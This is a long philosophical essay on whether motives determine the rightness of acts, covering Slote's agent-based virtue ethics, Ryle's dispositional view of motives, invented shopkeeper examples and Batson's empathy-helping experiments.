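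Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, doubted that anyone could rank motives. Most people rank bodily appetites below benevolence and the desire for knowledge, but Sidgwick found little agreement beyond a few such vague points. Philosophers disagreed more about how to rank motives than about which acts are right. The only motive that people commonly condemn in itself is the wish to hurt someone, and they sometimes excuse even that as righteous indignation. Ranking motives by kind also ignores how much is at stake. A diabetic who skips lunch to finish a crossword puts curiosity above appetite, but this isn't the right thing to do, because it endangers his health.

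### Slote's warm motives

Michael Slote's *Morals from Motives* (2001) presents the best-known modern theory of this type. Slote calls his ethics agent-based, meaning that acts are right or wrong only because of the motives or character they express. Rosalind Hursthouse also explains right acts through virtue, as those a virtuous person would characteristically do. But she explains the virtues by what human beings need to flourish, whereas Slote thinks nothing more basic explains why kindness is admirable. He also judges an act by the motive the person actually has, so an act isn't right merely because a kind person would have done the same thing.

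According to Copp and Sobel's *Morality and Virtue* (2004), Slote calls an act admirable if it expresses an admirable inner state, but he holds that people are obliged only to avoid acting from inferior motives. A nurse who tidies a cupboard out of habit does nothing wrong, because her motive is neutral.

Slote considers several candidates for the basic good motive. In one version the motive is inner strength, so benevolence would be admirable only because it shows strength. Slote rejects this version because compassion and kindness seem admirable in themselves. He calls the other versions "warm". In one of these, the best motive is equal benevolence towards everyone. In the version he prefers, it is caring, which allows people to care more about those close to them.

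In Slote's view, caring has to be balanced, as it is in a father who loves two children. The father gives each child substantial attention, even if one would benefit more from it, rather than trying to maximize their combined welfare. Slote thinks a caring person strikes a similar balance between the people close to her, taken as a group, and everybody else.

Copp and Sobel find Slote's idea of balance too vague to settle hard cases. If a woman can save either her husband or five strangers, either rescue could fit into a life that is balanced overall. They also suspect that Slote's judgments of motives depend on judgments of acts. Someone who would kill two strangers to save a loved one, but never three, has a kind of balance, but we don't admire it, and the reason seems to be that the killing is wrong.

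Slote later relied more on empathy, holding in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007) that an act is wrong if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. As Stohr explains, care and empathy are basically feelings, so Slote's theory is a form of sentimentalism, the view that morality rests on feelings such as sympathy and benevolence. He doesn't think that acting on sympathy is always right, because a truly caring person tries to find out what others need. But Stohr points out that on his view a person motivated by true care cannot do anything wrong. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* mentions someone who gives her sister money out of compassion and so keeps the sister's addiction going. Slote could reply that a more caring person would have asked what the money was for. But if she asked and her sister lied convincingly, he would have to say that giving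 the money was right, while most people would call it an excusable mistake.

### The malicious prosecutor

The case that has caused agent-based ethics the most trouble predates the theory. Sidgwick took it from Jeremy Bentham. A man prosecutes someone he believes to be guilty, as his duty requires, but does so out of malice.

Sidgwick grants that the prosecutor ought to get rid of his malice if he can. But nobody can always suppress a strong emotion, especially while doing what it prompts, and it would be absurd for him to drop the case if nobody else could bring it as properly. Sidgwick thinks the prosecutor can refuse to act from malice only where malice and duty prompt different conduct. For example, he can resist the temptation to insult the defendant or take unfair advantage of him. But when both motives prompt exactly the same act, he cannot make one of them the cause and exclude the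 other.

Sidgwick therefore judges whether an act is right by the intention, which for him includes every consequence the person foresees as certain or probable, wanted or not. A man who commits perjury to save his father's life has a good motive and a wrong intention. The prosecutor has a bad motive, but if his malice doesn't affect how he conducts the case, his intention can be what duty requires.

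Slote accepts the conclusion that Sidgwick thought absurd, or something close to it. He says the prosecutor has a duty to bring the case, because dropping it would show too little concern for the public. On this view, a prosecutor who brings the case out of malice does his duty but still acts wrongly.

Michael Brady argued that judging acts by people's actual motives leads to a paradox, and that judging them by what a virtuous person would do, as Hursthouse does, works no better. Daniel Doviak (2010), in *A New Form of Agent-Based Virtue Ethics*, finds essentially the same objection in Brady, Daniel Jacobson and Thomas Hurka. Suppose the prosecutor can't hand the case to a colleague. If he prosecutes, he acts wrongly because of his malice, and if he doesn't, he acts wrongly because of his neglect. We would ordinarily say that by prosecuting he does the right thing for the wrong reason, but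 this is impossible on Slote's theory, because a bad motive always makes the act wrong. The theory also doesn't help him decide what to do.

Ramon Das gives a starker example. A man dives into a swimming pool to save a drowning child. He doesn't care about the child and only wants to impress the mother, hoping to sleep with her. It is hard to believe that he does something wrong by diving in. Copp and Sobel explain that you ought to save a drowning person because otherwise a life will be lost, whatever your motive. They compare virtue to a telescope, which helps people see what already matters, and reject the picture of it as a searchlight in a world without moral features of its own.

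### Motives that nobody can summon

Many philosophers accept the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Fink's *Acting with Good Intentions* quotes W. D. Ross, who used this principle to argue that nobody ever has a duty to act from a good motive. People can choose to dive into a pool to save a child, but they can't choose at a moment's notice to care about the child. The most they can do is cultivate the motive so that they have it next time.

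Slote replies that his theory requires only that people not act from bad motives. Even a thoroughly malevolent man who sees someone he could hurt can refrain, and refraining would not be wrong because it would not express his malevolence.

Fink sees two difficulties with this. The first concerns Doviak's example of a wicked man who could hold back only because he was afraid of prison. If that fear is also a bad motive, he acts wrongly whatever he does, though most people would call it neutral. The second difficulty doesn't depend on how we classify fear. If people ought to resist acting from bad motives whenever they can, the man at the pool ought to stay on his sunbed, since he has no better motive for saving the child.

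The reply also conflicts with another part of Slote's theory. Slote judges an act by a person's total motivation, so someone who acts from love for one person is still to blame for neglecting everyone else. Copp and Sobel point out that everything a malevolent man does, including refraining, comes from his total motivation. Their example is Marisa Coulter in Philip Pullman's novel *The Amber Spyglass*, a cruel and corrupt woman who gives up her life to save her daughter. If we judge her sacrifice by her motivation as a whole, it was wrong, and letting her daughter die would have been no worse. They suggest that Slote should count only the motives without which the person might not have done the act. This would make Coulter's sacrifice right, but it would not help the man at the pool, whose only motive is bad.

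### Adding up virtue and vice

People often have more than one motive for the same act. Julia Driver asked how a theory like Slote's could judge such acts, and Jacobson suggested that a single act could be both right and wrong. The problem is clearest when an act is overdetermined, meaning that the person had two motives and either alone would have been enough to make her act. Doviak's example is a philanthropist who pays for a hospital both because she loves the city and because she loves her reputation.

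Doviak's solution is to count everything in a person's state of mind, including beliefs, intentions and emotions as well as motives. Each virtue that an act expresses gets a score between 0 and 1, and each vice a score between 0 and −1. The sum is the act's "net intrinsic virtue value". *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* uses the example of someone who gives to charity partly from benevolence, scoring 0.5, and partly from an unhealthy pride, scoring −0.4, for a total of 0.1. An act is right if nothing else the person could do at the time has a higher total.

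Doviak doesn't give figures for the prosecutor, but these would fit his reasoning:

| What the act would express | Prosecuting | Dropping the case |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the public | 0.4 | 0 |
| Respect for his office | 0.5 | 0 |
| Malice | −0.6 | 0 |
| Indifference to the public | 0 | −0.5 |
| Neglect of his office | 0 | −0.4 |
| Total | 0.3 | −0.9 |

The prosecutor ought to bring the case, and he acts rightly despite his malice. The philanthropist's gift has a single total, so it gets a single verdict. The wicked man's options both have negative totals, but hurting an innocent person would express cruelty and injustice and so score far lower than holding back out of fear. He therefore ought to hold back, and he is able to. At least one of a person's options always has the highest total, so the person can always do something right.

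*Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* gives two counterexamples. In the first, the man at the pool could also have saved the child out of obnoxious self-righteousness, which is a little less deplorable than wanting to impress the mother. Saving the child to impress her then has the lower total, so the view implies that it was wrong. In the second, Larry loves stealing and is considering only whether to steal out of envy or out of boredom. Boredom scores better, so the view implies that he ought to steal out of boredom. This example is weaker, because it treats not stealing as unavailable to Larry merely because he isn't considering it. The pool example is harder to answer, since common sense says that the man did the right thing even if he could have done it from a slightly better motive.

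The prosecutor's scores raise a further doubt. He was supposed to be acting from malice, so 0.4 for concern about the public seems generous. Suppose he cares about neither the public nor his office. If this indifference counts against him whether or not he prosecutes, the totals become −1.5 for prosecuting and −0.9 for dropping the case, which implies that he ought to let the criminal go. Doviak could answer that indifference counts only when it shows in what a person does, and that it doesn't show when he prosecutes. But the only reason it doesn't show seems to be that prosecuting is what the public needs. The score would then depend on the merits of the act, which it was meant to determine.

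Fink keeps the agent-based approach but replaces motives with intentions, which people can choose. On his account, a doctor who withdraws life support to spare a dying patient pain acts compassionately, even if her motive isn't compassion. If her aim is to save the hospital money, she acts callously. This answers Ross's argument, but it gives up the claim that motives make acts right.

Another objection applies to Doviak's theory as well as Slote's. *Agent based Theories of Right Action* holds that people ought to be able to use a moral theory to decide what to do, and that for many motives directed at other people they cannot permissibly use an agent-based one. One reason to think so is that if Hilda stopped in the corridor to work out whether answering the bell would express more compassion than finishing her notes, she would be thinking about herself, much like the people Williams called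 morally self-indulgent.

### Eggs and firefighters

Even if Slote or Doviak could answer all these objections, their approach would be hard to combine with a skill account. Schuster (2023) argues in *The Skill Model* that skill requires a standard of success that doesn't depend on the skilled person. An archer's standard is hitting the target, and a sunny-side-up egg should have a set white and a runny yolk, whoever cooks it.

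The standard need not be a recipe, since no recipe covers every pan and stove. A skilled cook can fail if her stove breaks, but she knows what she is aiming at. A beginner knows this too, and can see from a hard yolk that she cooked the egg too long. Imitating an expert is not enough, because the beginner has to know which of the expert's habits matter.

Schuster mainly criticizes philosophers such as Hursthouse and Annas, who in his view hold that acts are right because virtuous people would do them. The dispute is about what makes acts right, since everyone can agree that a wise friend is often the best evidence of what is right. Schuster thinks that these philosophers cannot also compare virtue to skills such as cooking and chess, because if those are good models of virtue, then acts are right by some independent standard, and virtue is the ability to meet it. He adds that Slote's view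 is open to the same criticism.

Jason Swartwood tries to avoid the dilemma with the example of expert firefighters. They have to protect the crew, the residents and the building, and they still make good decisions about what to do overall, so a skill can involve weighing many things at once. Schuster replies with Stichter's point that the ends of a skill are fixed, since firefighters don't have to work out what they are there to protect. (Jacobson posed a similar dilemma, but he concluded that virtue cannot both be like a skill and enable people to judge what to do all things considered. Schuster thinks that firefighters prove him wrong about this.)

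Cheng-hung Tsai argues that skilled people also choose their ends. A competitive swimmer and someone who swims for therapy both want to be at home in the water, but they set different goals. Schuster answers that meeting one's own goal doesn't amount to skill. A novice who meets a goal of swimming one length is still a poor swimmer, while a chess master who fails to beat a supercomputer but lasts forty moves has played very well. This seems right, and it is a problem for any account of virtue as a skill that lets people set their own standard of living well. Stichter himself admits that living well is so broad and vague a target that people would find it difficult to tell whether they were succeeding.

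On Slote's theory, a learner would get even less help. Suppose a trainee nurse tells a frightened man a joke to cheer him up, and he turns his face to the wall. If her kind motive made the joke right, she has done nothing that needs correcting. Slote could reply that a caring trainee would mind that the joke had failed and would try something else next time. She would, but she would be judging her success by how the man felt, which is the kind of independent standard Schuster has in mind.

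Schuster suggests keeping the skill model and accepting independent standards. Driver's theory of virtue is a strong version of this approach. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* explains that for Driver, virtues are dispositions that systematically produce good consequences and do not in general require good motives. On that definition, Joan may have had the nurse's virtues all along. The paper's counterexample is a devil who keeps trying to hurt a woman, Sarah, while God ensures that every attempt leaves her better off. The devil systematically does Sarah good, but nobody would call him virtuous.

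The paper proposes that we decide which dispositions to encourage mainly by their effects on people, but that a person has a virtue only if the reasons for encouraging the disposition are also what move them. Helpfulness is worth encouraging because it makes life better for those who need help, so a helpful person is virtuous if she helps for that reason. When Joan worked only for her wages, she had a disposition worth encouraging, and the hospital encouraged it by paying her.

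## Could facts about what someone would do settle what moves them?

If the hospital had cut its wages by a third in the years when Joan worked only for the money, she would have left within the month, while Hilda would probably have stayed as long as she could afford to. Nothing in their charts distinguishes them, so the natural place to look for a difference is in what they would do if things changed. Perhaps enough facts of this kind would settle what moves each of them, even though no record of their past work could.

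In III.8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle relies on facts about what someone would do when he describes people who seem brave but aren't. Of these, professional soldiers matter most for skill accounts of virtue. They know from experience that many alarms in war are empty, and their skill with weapons lets them fight like trained athletes against amateurs. This skill produces the same conduct as courage until the enemy has more men and better equipment. Then the professionals are the first to run, whereas citizen troops die at their posts, as happened at the temple of Hermes.

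Other men who only seem brave give way under different changes in circumstances. Sanguine men are confident because they have often won, and they run when they start to lose. Men who don't know what they are facing run when they find out, as the Argives did when the troops they had taken for Sicyonians turned out to be Spartans. Some commanders dig a trench behind their soldiers to stop them retreating, and those soldiers would presumably retreat without it.

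Aristotle also thinks that sudden alarms reveal more about character than expected ones. He reasons that people with time to prepare can choose a brave act by calculation, but a sudden act has to come from character. Sudden alarms are a good test for calculation, but they work less well on soldiers who have drilled for surprise attacks, because training produces sudden responses too. A cashier who hands back a dropped banknote without thinking may be honest or may just be in the habit of doing it.

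Roochnik's "recognition problem" is the difficulty of telling brave people from those who merely look brave. He imagines a ship in a storm. An experienced sailor stays calm because he knows the waves are harmless. A passenger on his first voyage thinks he is about to drown but doesn't give in to his fear. Someone who knows neither man sees two calm people. Roochnik suggests that a device for measuring the bodily signs of fear and pleasure could distinguish a brave man from one who has to fight down his fear. But a professional soldier who expects to win would give a calm reading too, so we would also have to know what he expected.

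The citizen-soldier is even harder to tell apart from the brave man, because he too stays and dies. He fears disgrace and wants honour, and increasing the danger will not reveal these motives. We would have to ask what he would do without the people whose opinion he cares about.

### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon uses what people would do to judge what moves them. He tells of Gyges, a shepherd who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning its setting inwards makes him invisible. Gyges then seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the kingdom. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave exactly like an unjust one, which would show that he had been just only because he had to be.

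Glaucon also describes the opposite test, in which everybody thinks a just man unjust until the day he dies. He contrasts this man with a perfectly unjust one who, like a skilled pilot or doctor, knows the limits of his powers and can recover from a slip, and whose greatest achievement is a reputation for justice. Glaucon says that as long as people honour a just man, nobody can tell whether he cares about justice or only about the honours.

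Both tests take away the rewards of a good reputation, but other motives remain. Someone who stayed honest while wearing the ring might be afraid of the gods, or might enjoy thinking of himself as the one man it couldn't corrupt. Giving way also doesn't prove that a man was never honest. He may have cared about honesty a good deal, but less than he cared about a kingdom. The test could even produce the dishonesty it seems to reveal, if ten years of invisibility turned an honest man into a thief.

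In ordinary life, people sometimes have a weaker version of the ring's power. When the hospital had to choose one nurse to work nights alone, with no one checking, it was in effect deciding who would have that power.

### Vanity and brittle glass

Glaucon's story suggests that a motive is hidden inside a person until the ring reveals it. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked this picture in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, readers have taken him to be arguing for philosophical behaviourism, roughly the view that talk about someone's mind is talk about how they behave and tend to behave.

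We can explain why a window broke by saying that a stone hit it, which reports an event. We can also say that the glass was brittle, which reports no further event but means that the glass would shatter if something struck it. Ryle thinks that motives explain acts in the way that brittleness explains breakages. To say that a man boasted from vanity is to say that he boasted on meeting a stranger, and that he does whatever he thinks will win admiration and envy whenever he sees a chance of winning them.

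He gives several arguments against treating motives as inner feelings that cause acts. If there were a special feeling of vanity, vain people would be the first to know they were vain, but they are usually the last. A man who studies logic because it interests him doesn't feel pangs of interest as he works, and if he did, they would distract him. Above all, nobody could ever find out that a feeling inside someone else had caused what they did, yet we discover other people's motives all the time.

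Ryle describes a man who gives up a well-paid job for a humble government post, and who may have done it from patriotism or to escape military service. We can ask him, but he may not be frank, even with himself. So we consider whether his other words and actions fit a man who is timid and dislikes regimentation, or one who cares little about money and would sacrifice anything to win the war. A fair-minded friend may judge this better than he can. His feelings count for less, since some sentimental patriots feel great pride at a parade but take care never to march in one.

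Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, objects that a person can act from vanity once without being vain. People also act out of character, as Joan did when she sat with the dying man for two hours after her shift and told nobody. If her motive that night had to be one of her general tendencies, it would have been money. Alvarez adds that we call people generous because they have acted from generosity often enough, so a person must be able to act from generosity before having the trait.

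This is right about traits of character, but a tendency need not last for years. Some materials, for example, are brittle only while cold. During those two hours, Joan would have stayed even if nobody could have found out, and she would have gone home if the man's daughter had arrived to sit with him. These facts distinguish her motive from the hope of a bonus, although they stopped being true in the morning. Ryle's followers can therefore stop claiming that a motive is a trait and still hold that it is a tendency.

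### Two reasons for one visit

In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson posed a harder problem for this approach. He pointed out that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose a woman visits her aunt, whose flat overlooks a football ground, on the day of a match. She tends to visit people she is fond of, including her aunt, and she tends to go where she can see football, so either tendency would lead us to expect the visit. But she may have gone only for the football. In that case, Davidson thought, her wish to see the match explains the visit and her fondness for her aunt doesn't, because only the wish caused it.

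According to Capraru's *Why are people often rational?*, most philosophers have since accepted that reasons cause actions. Capraru agrees, but thinks that some of Davidson's opponents, such as Ginet, Wilson and Sehon, have answered this particular argument. He argues instead that people often do what they have reason to do, and that this would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons had no influence on them.

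A defender of Ryle could reply to Davidson by asking whether the woman would have gone if there had been no match. If she wouldn't have, she went for the football. This reply works for her visit, but to see how widely it works, we need cases where people's motives are combined in more complicated ways.

### Three shopkeepers

Kant's shopkeeper had only one motive for charging a child the same as everyone else. Suppose instead that three shopkeepers on one street each sell a child a bag of sugar for the usual £2, though the child would have paid £3.

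Percy charges £2 because customers talk, and a reputation for cheating children would cost him more than a pound. Agnes charges £2 because it is the fair price, and she never thinks about her reputation. Edwin also charges £2 because it is fair. He knows that cheating is bad for trade, but this plays no part in what he does today. It is a reserve motive that would keep him charging £2 if he ever stopped caring about fairness.

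| Circumstances | Percy | Agnes | Edwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are today | £2 | £2 | £2 |
| Nobody could ever find out | £3 | £2 | £2 |
| The shopkeeper has stopped caring about fairness, but customers still talk | £2 | Any price | £2 |
| The shopkeeper has stopped caring about fairness, and nobody could find out | £3 | Any price | £3 |

Percy is easy to separate from the other two, because he would overcharge a child whose family was emigrating in the morning and they wouldn't. Agnes and Edwin are the hardest pair to separate, because they charge the same however we change the customers, the gossip or the state of trade. Only a change in the shopkeepers themselves would separate them, for instance if each fell into a depression and no longer cared whether anyone got a fair deal. Agnes would then have nothing to keep her charging £2, while Edwin would still care about his trade. We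 can't cause such a change to see what happens, and if it happened by itself, we might wonder whether we were still learning about the person who had sold the sugar.

This doesn't matter much to the child, who can trust either of them. Edwin may even be the more reliable, because he has a reserve motive. But that motive played no part in today's sale, so it gives us no reason to think less of the sale.

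Suppose a fourth shopkeeper, Oscar, has Edwin's motives in reverse. Today he charges £2 for the sake of trade, with fairness as a backup motive. If nobody could find out what he charged, he would still charge £2, out of fairness. If he stopped caring about fairness, he would still charge £2 as long as customers talked. With neither motive, he would charge £3. Oscar's column in the table would match Edwin's exactly, yet Edwin dealt honestly today because he is honest, and Oscar did so for business.

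Asking what someone would have done without the motive that moved him worked for the football match, but it doesn't distinguish Edwin from Oscar. Both would still have charged £2. Davidson can say that they still differ in what caused the price. Similarly, two wards might have identical lamps, one running on the mains with a generator in reserve and the other on the generator with the mains in reserve. Both lamps would stay lit through the same failures, but an electrician could still find out which source was powering each.

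### When both motives are at work

Edwin wants trade and Oscar has a sense of fairness, but neither motive is moving him today. In an overdetermined act, by contrast, two motives are at work and either would have been enough. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, describes a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to help her career and to relieve suffering.

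Richard Henson suggested in 1979 that there are two ways of giving credit for acts like this. One treats moral worth like a medal for gallantry, given only for doing one's duty against resistance. The other treats it like a report on a soldier's fitness for service, so that an act has moral worth if the motive of duty was present and would have been enough by itself, whatever other motives contributed. If we allow compassion to count as duty does, the politician's act has moral worth on the second view.

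Barbara Herman objected in 1981 that this gives credit for acts that are right only by luck. Two motives that favour the same act now may conflict later, and a person could then act wrongly from the same motives. In Fearnley's example, the politician has pushed through welfare cuts that sent many people to food banks. On the day of her visit, she learns that the newspapers have dropped a flattering story and plan to call her a hypocrite if she goes. She might then stay at home.

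Invented figures show how she could pass Henson's test and fail Herman's. Suppose compassion pulls her towards the food bank with a strength of 30 and ambition with a strength of 40, while the prospect of a free Saturday pulls the other way with a strength of 20. Either motive is enough by itself, since she would still go by 30 to 20 without ambition and by 40 to 20 without compassion. But once the newspapers turn against her, ambition also pulls her away from the food bank, and she stays at home by 60 to 30. Removing one motive therefore tests whether the other is enough alone, but not whether it would outweigh the first if the two conflicted.

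Fearnley thinks the harder test is fair, because the politician treats her career as a reason for going and isn't merely influenced by it. But it would be wrong to deny credit to every act with mixed motives, since nobody thinks less of a man for enjoying the company when he helps a friend move house. Fearnley gives a person credit if they would also have done the right thing, for the right reasons, in a range of fairly normal circumstances, and more credit the wider that range is. Abnormal circumstances don't count, so a woman who runs a marathon for charity doesn't lose credit just because she would have given up if she had broken her ankle at the start.

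*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits 2010) defends the simpler view that people deserve credit for right acts when they do them for the right reasons. In one example, a fanatical dog-lover risks his life to save some strangers, but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. His rescue still seems admirable. An appeal to what he would do in normal circumstances might explain this, because dogs aren't often in danger at such moments. But suppose this dog falls into a river most days, so that its owner would usually have been busy rescuing it. I doubt we should admire him any less on the day he does save the strangers.

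What the dog-lover would have done shows how strongly the strangers' need moved him compared with his love for his dog, but it doesn't show that something other than their need moved him. Ryle makes a similar point about a miser who is rather fond of gardening. The miser would give up his orchids to keep a little money, but he is still fond of gardening, because the strength of a motive is always a matter of what else it can outweigh. Similarly, Agnes might cheat a customer to pay for her son's operation. We would learn that she valued something more than fairness, but we could still believe that she had set the price of the sugar out of fairness.

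Oskar Schindler, the German factory owner who saved hundreds of Jewish workers from the Nazis, might have done the same in most of the situations he could easily have been in, or in hardly any others. Sorensen (2014), in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, thinks that this affects how much praise he deserves, but that what he actually did matters more than what he would have done in any other situation. Someone might object that we judge drivers by a standard test, not by how they happen to drive on a given day. Sorensen replies that it would be very strange if their actual accidents counted for nothing.

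### Pain that nobody shows

Ryle modelled motives on brittleness, but what would happen to an object if it were struck doesn't always show whether it is brittle. The philosopher Mark Johnston pointed out that a fragile glass with the right packing inside it would survive a knock, though it is still fragile. David Lewis described the opposite case. Whenever the Hater of Styrofoam hears someone strike a foam dish, he rushes over and tears it apart. The dish reliably comes to pieces after being struck, but it isn't fragile.

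What someone would do does not always show whether they care. A shy man may care about his sick neighbour but turn back at her gate every time because he is terrified of intruding. A nurse who cares about nobody will answer every bell if a strict supervisor follows her round the ward.

Hilary Putnam used a more extreme case against behaviourism in the 1960s. He imagined a community of "super-Spartans" who think it important never to show pain. After years of training, the adults can go through agony without wincing or crying out, although they will admit in a pleasant voice that it hurts. Putnam then imagined people who no longer admit it and behave as if they had never heard of pain, though they still feel it and hate it. If this makes sense, being in pain can't be the same thing as tending to behave in certain ways.

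The same could be true of compassion. Ruth, the imaginary nurse who believes that her patients' lives matter but has no emotions about them, might work beside Hilda, a super-Spartan who suffers with every patient but never shows it. No one could use charts, films or interviews to tell them apart.

A behaviourist can answer that the super-Spartans would scream if they gave up their ideal. That is probably true, but it explains their pain by bringing in another state of mind, their devotion to the ideal. The same difficulty arises with the shopkeepers. When nobody can find out, Percy charges £3 only if he believes that nobody can and wants the extra pound. What people would do always depends on several of their beliefs and wishes, so we can't list the behaviour that goes with one motive without mentioning other states of mind.

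The perfect actor is the reverse of the super-Spartan, who feels pain but never shows it. The actor shows every sign of a feeling he doesn't have. Ryle mentions an ordinary actor, who wrinkles his brow because he wants to look perplexed, whereas a perplexed man wrinkles his without meaning to. An ordinary actor has some purpose in acting, and in some circumstances he would serve it better by stopping, for example once the audience has left. But a man might behave with perfect kindness because he believes that a god is always watching and will reward him after his death. Gyges' ring, which makes its wearer invisible, wouldn't change how he behaves, because he believes the god would still see him. Only the loss of his belief would reveal his motive, and he may die without losing it.

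### No proof, and nothing further

These examples seem to support a gloomy conclusion about other people's motives, but it is easy to confuse the claim that no finite amount of behaviour proves what moves a person with the claim that a motive is just a set of that person's tendencies.

It is true that no finite number of sales proves that Agnes would never cheat, just as no finite number of tests proves that a bridge would never fall. Ryle accepted this. He said that finding out someone's motives is like other reasoning from instances, in which we can make mistakes and also correct them. It is a mistake to conclude that motives must be hidden inner things because we can never be certain of them, or that they must be nothing but tendencies because we can usually work them out.

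Whether a motive is more than a set of tendencies depends partly on which tendencies we count. Ryle included daydreams, plans and feelings. Eric Schwitzgebel has developed this idea in an account of belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there when he wants one, to conclude that he can offer a guest a drink, and to feel surprised if he finds the fridge empty. On Schwitzgebel's view, the belief consists in having enough such dispositions. Applied to motives, his approach would count what a person would notice, think about, hope for and regret.

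This resolves most of the difficult cases. The super-Spartan Hilda is disposed to grieve, and Ruth isn't. The perfectly kind believer would feel cheated if he learned that his god didn't reward him, even if he went on being kind out of habit. Joan, who made herself really worry about her patients to get the bonus, was also disposed to be pleased when a dying man had already filled in his questionnaire. We can learn a great deal about what people care about from a wide enough range of their feelings, including those they would have about things that never happen.

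The wider account loses what made behaviourism attractive, the promise to explain the mind by something that anyone could observe. Once a tendency to feel grief is part of the explanation, we have to understand grief before we can use the explanation, and the super-Spartan's tendencies are no easier to observe than her compassion was.

The account helps with Edwin and Oscar too, though not completely. As Edwin rang up the sugar, he may have been thinking about the child, while Oscar was thinking about the woman behind her in the queue, who gossips. If so, their attention differed, and we no longer need to ask what they would have charged. But most people in a shop have both thoughts. Suppose that both men glanced at the child and the gossip and felt pleased with the sale, and that they would have been equally disappointed if the child had complained and equally annoyed if the gossip had.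 Someone who thinks that motives are just tendencies should then say that there is no difference between the two men, and that it was never true that one of them was honest today and the other merely prudent.

That answer is hard to believe about the lamps, where the current comes from the mains or from the generator whether or not anybody checks. People may be less clear-cut, and when two motives are this closely matched, it may sometimes not be settled which of them moved the person. But I can't see why it should never be settled. If it ever is, then Davidson was right that a motive has to do something as well as be there, and a complete list of what Edwin would do and feel would still leave out something about why he charged £2. Edwin might not be able to supply it himself, since he would probably say that £2 is the fair price, and so would Oscar.

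## What have experiments on helping shown about people's motives?

Edwin and Oscar would explain their prices in the same words, so asking them would not reveal their motives. Psychologists who study helping rarely rely on such explanations. They set up a situation in which somebody needs help, then change it so that people with different motives would act differently. In-Mind's *Altruism*, written by some of these psychologists, compares a single helpful act to one equation with two unknowns. A student who seems keenly interested in a course may only want a better grade. If the interest continues after the grades are given, a better grade was not the student's ultimate goal.

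An ultimate goal is something a person wants for its own sake. In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Roedder use this idea to explain the long-running dispute between psychological egoists and psychological altruists. Egoists hold that everything people do is ultimately self-interested. Altruists agree that much of it is, but think that people sometimes act from an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. When Joan worked only for her wages, she presumably wanted her patients to recover, but only because the hospital sacks careless nurses. If egoists are right, Hilda's concern also serves something she ultimately wants for herself, and nobody has ever had the compassion that she seemed to have and Joan seemed to lack.

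### Taking Elaine's place

The American psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades testing egoism against the old idea that pity makes people help. By "empathy" he means feeling sympathetic, warm and tender towards someone in need, rather than feeling alarmed or upset oneself. People who feel empathy help more, but egoists can explain that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the seventeenth-century writer John Aubrey described Thomas Hobbes giving alms to a beggar. When asked why, Hobbes said that relieving the man's distress also relieved his own.

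If Hobbes gave to the beggar only to relieve his own distress, he could have walked away instead. Batson and his colleagues designed an experiment around this possibility in 1981. Each of 44 female students watched what she took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks as she worked on a task. Elaine was the researchers' accomplice, and the broadcast was a recording. She appeared to be suffering and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

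People tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them, so the researchers showed each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half the students, the answers were very like their own, and for the other half they were very different. The researchers also varied how easy it was to escape. They told some students that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more rounds of shocks, and told the others that they could go. These are the numbers who offered to take the shocks:

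| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 2 of 11 (18%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Difficult escape | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Ten of the eleven students who felt for Elaine offered to take her place, although they could have left, as most of the other students did. If empathy works only by making people uncomfortable, these students should have left too. Batson concluded that they wanted Elaine to stop suffering, and not just to stop watching her suffer.

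Groups of eleven are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the team ran six such experiments and found the same pattern in five. In the exception, the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", and even students who felt a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. This gives egoism little support, because people can care about others and, like Markovits's dog-lover, care about something else more.

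The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, which Stich and Doris wrote with two colleagues, raises a better objection. Students who left the room would no longer see Elaine, but they might still think about her. Few people would expect to feel better after walking out on their own mother when she was in grave distress. If the students who felt for Elaine expected to keep thinking about her, helping was the only way to relieve their own discomfort, and egoism would predict the same results.

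Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009. They told some participants that a training session would soon erase their memories of the person in need, and others that it would preserve them. Those who felt empathy were more likely to help even when they expected to forget. So the egoism in Hobbes's reply does not explain how people behave in experiments like these, though other forms of egoism might.

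### Helping Janet in secret

In 1986 Fultz, Batson and others tested whether pity leads people to help by making them more afraid of what others will think if they refuse. They asked students to read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student hoping to find a friend. They told some readers to stay objective, and others to imagine how Janet felt. Each student then received an unexpected invitation to spend time with her. In one version, students replied in a sealed envelope and nobody would ever know who had refused. In the other, both the experimenter and Janet would find out. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more of their time than those told to stay objective, whether or not anyone would know.

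The main experiment by Fultz and his colleagues had only 32 participants. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated it with 280 students, and neither the instructions nor the secrecy made a significant difference to how much they helped. Students who reported more empathy did help more, so the researchers call their replication partially successful. But Fultz and his colleagues could say that empathy caused the helping because they had assigned the instructions at random. If the instructions have no effect, students who feel more empathy may help more because they differ from the rest in other ways, such as how their parents raised them.

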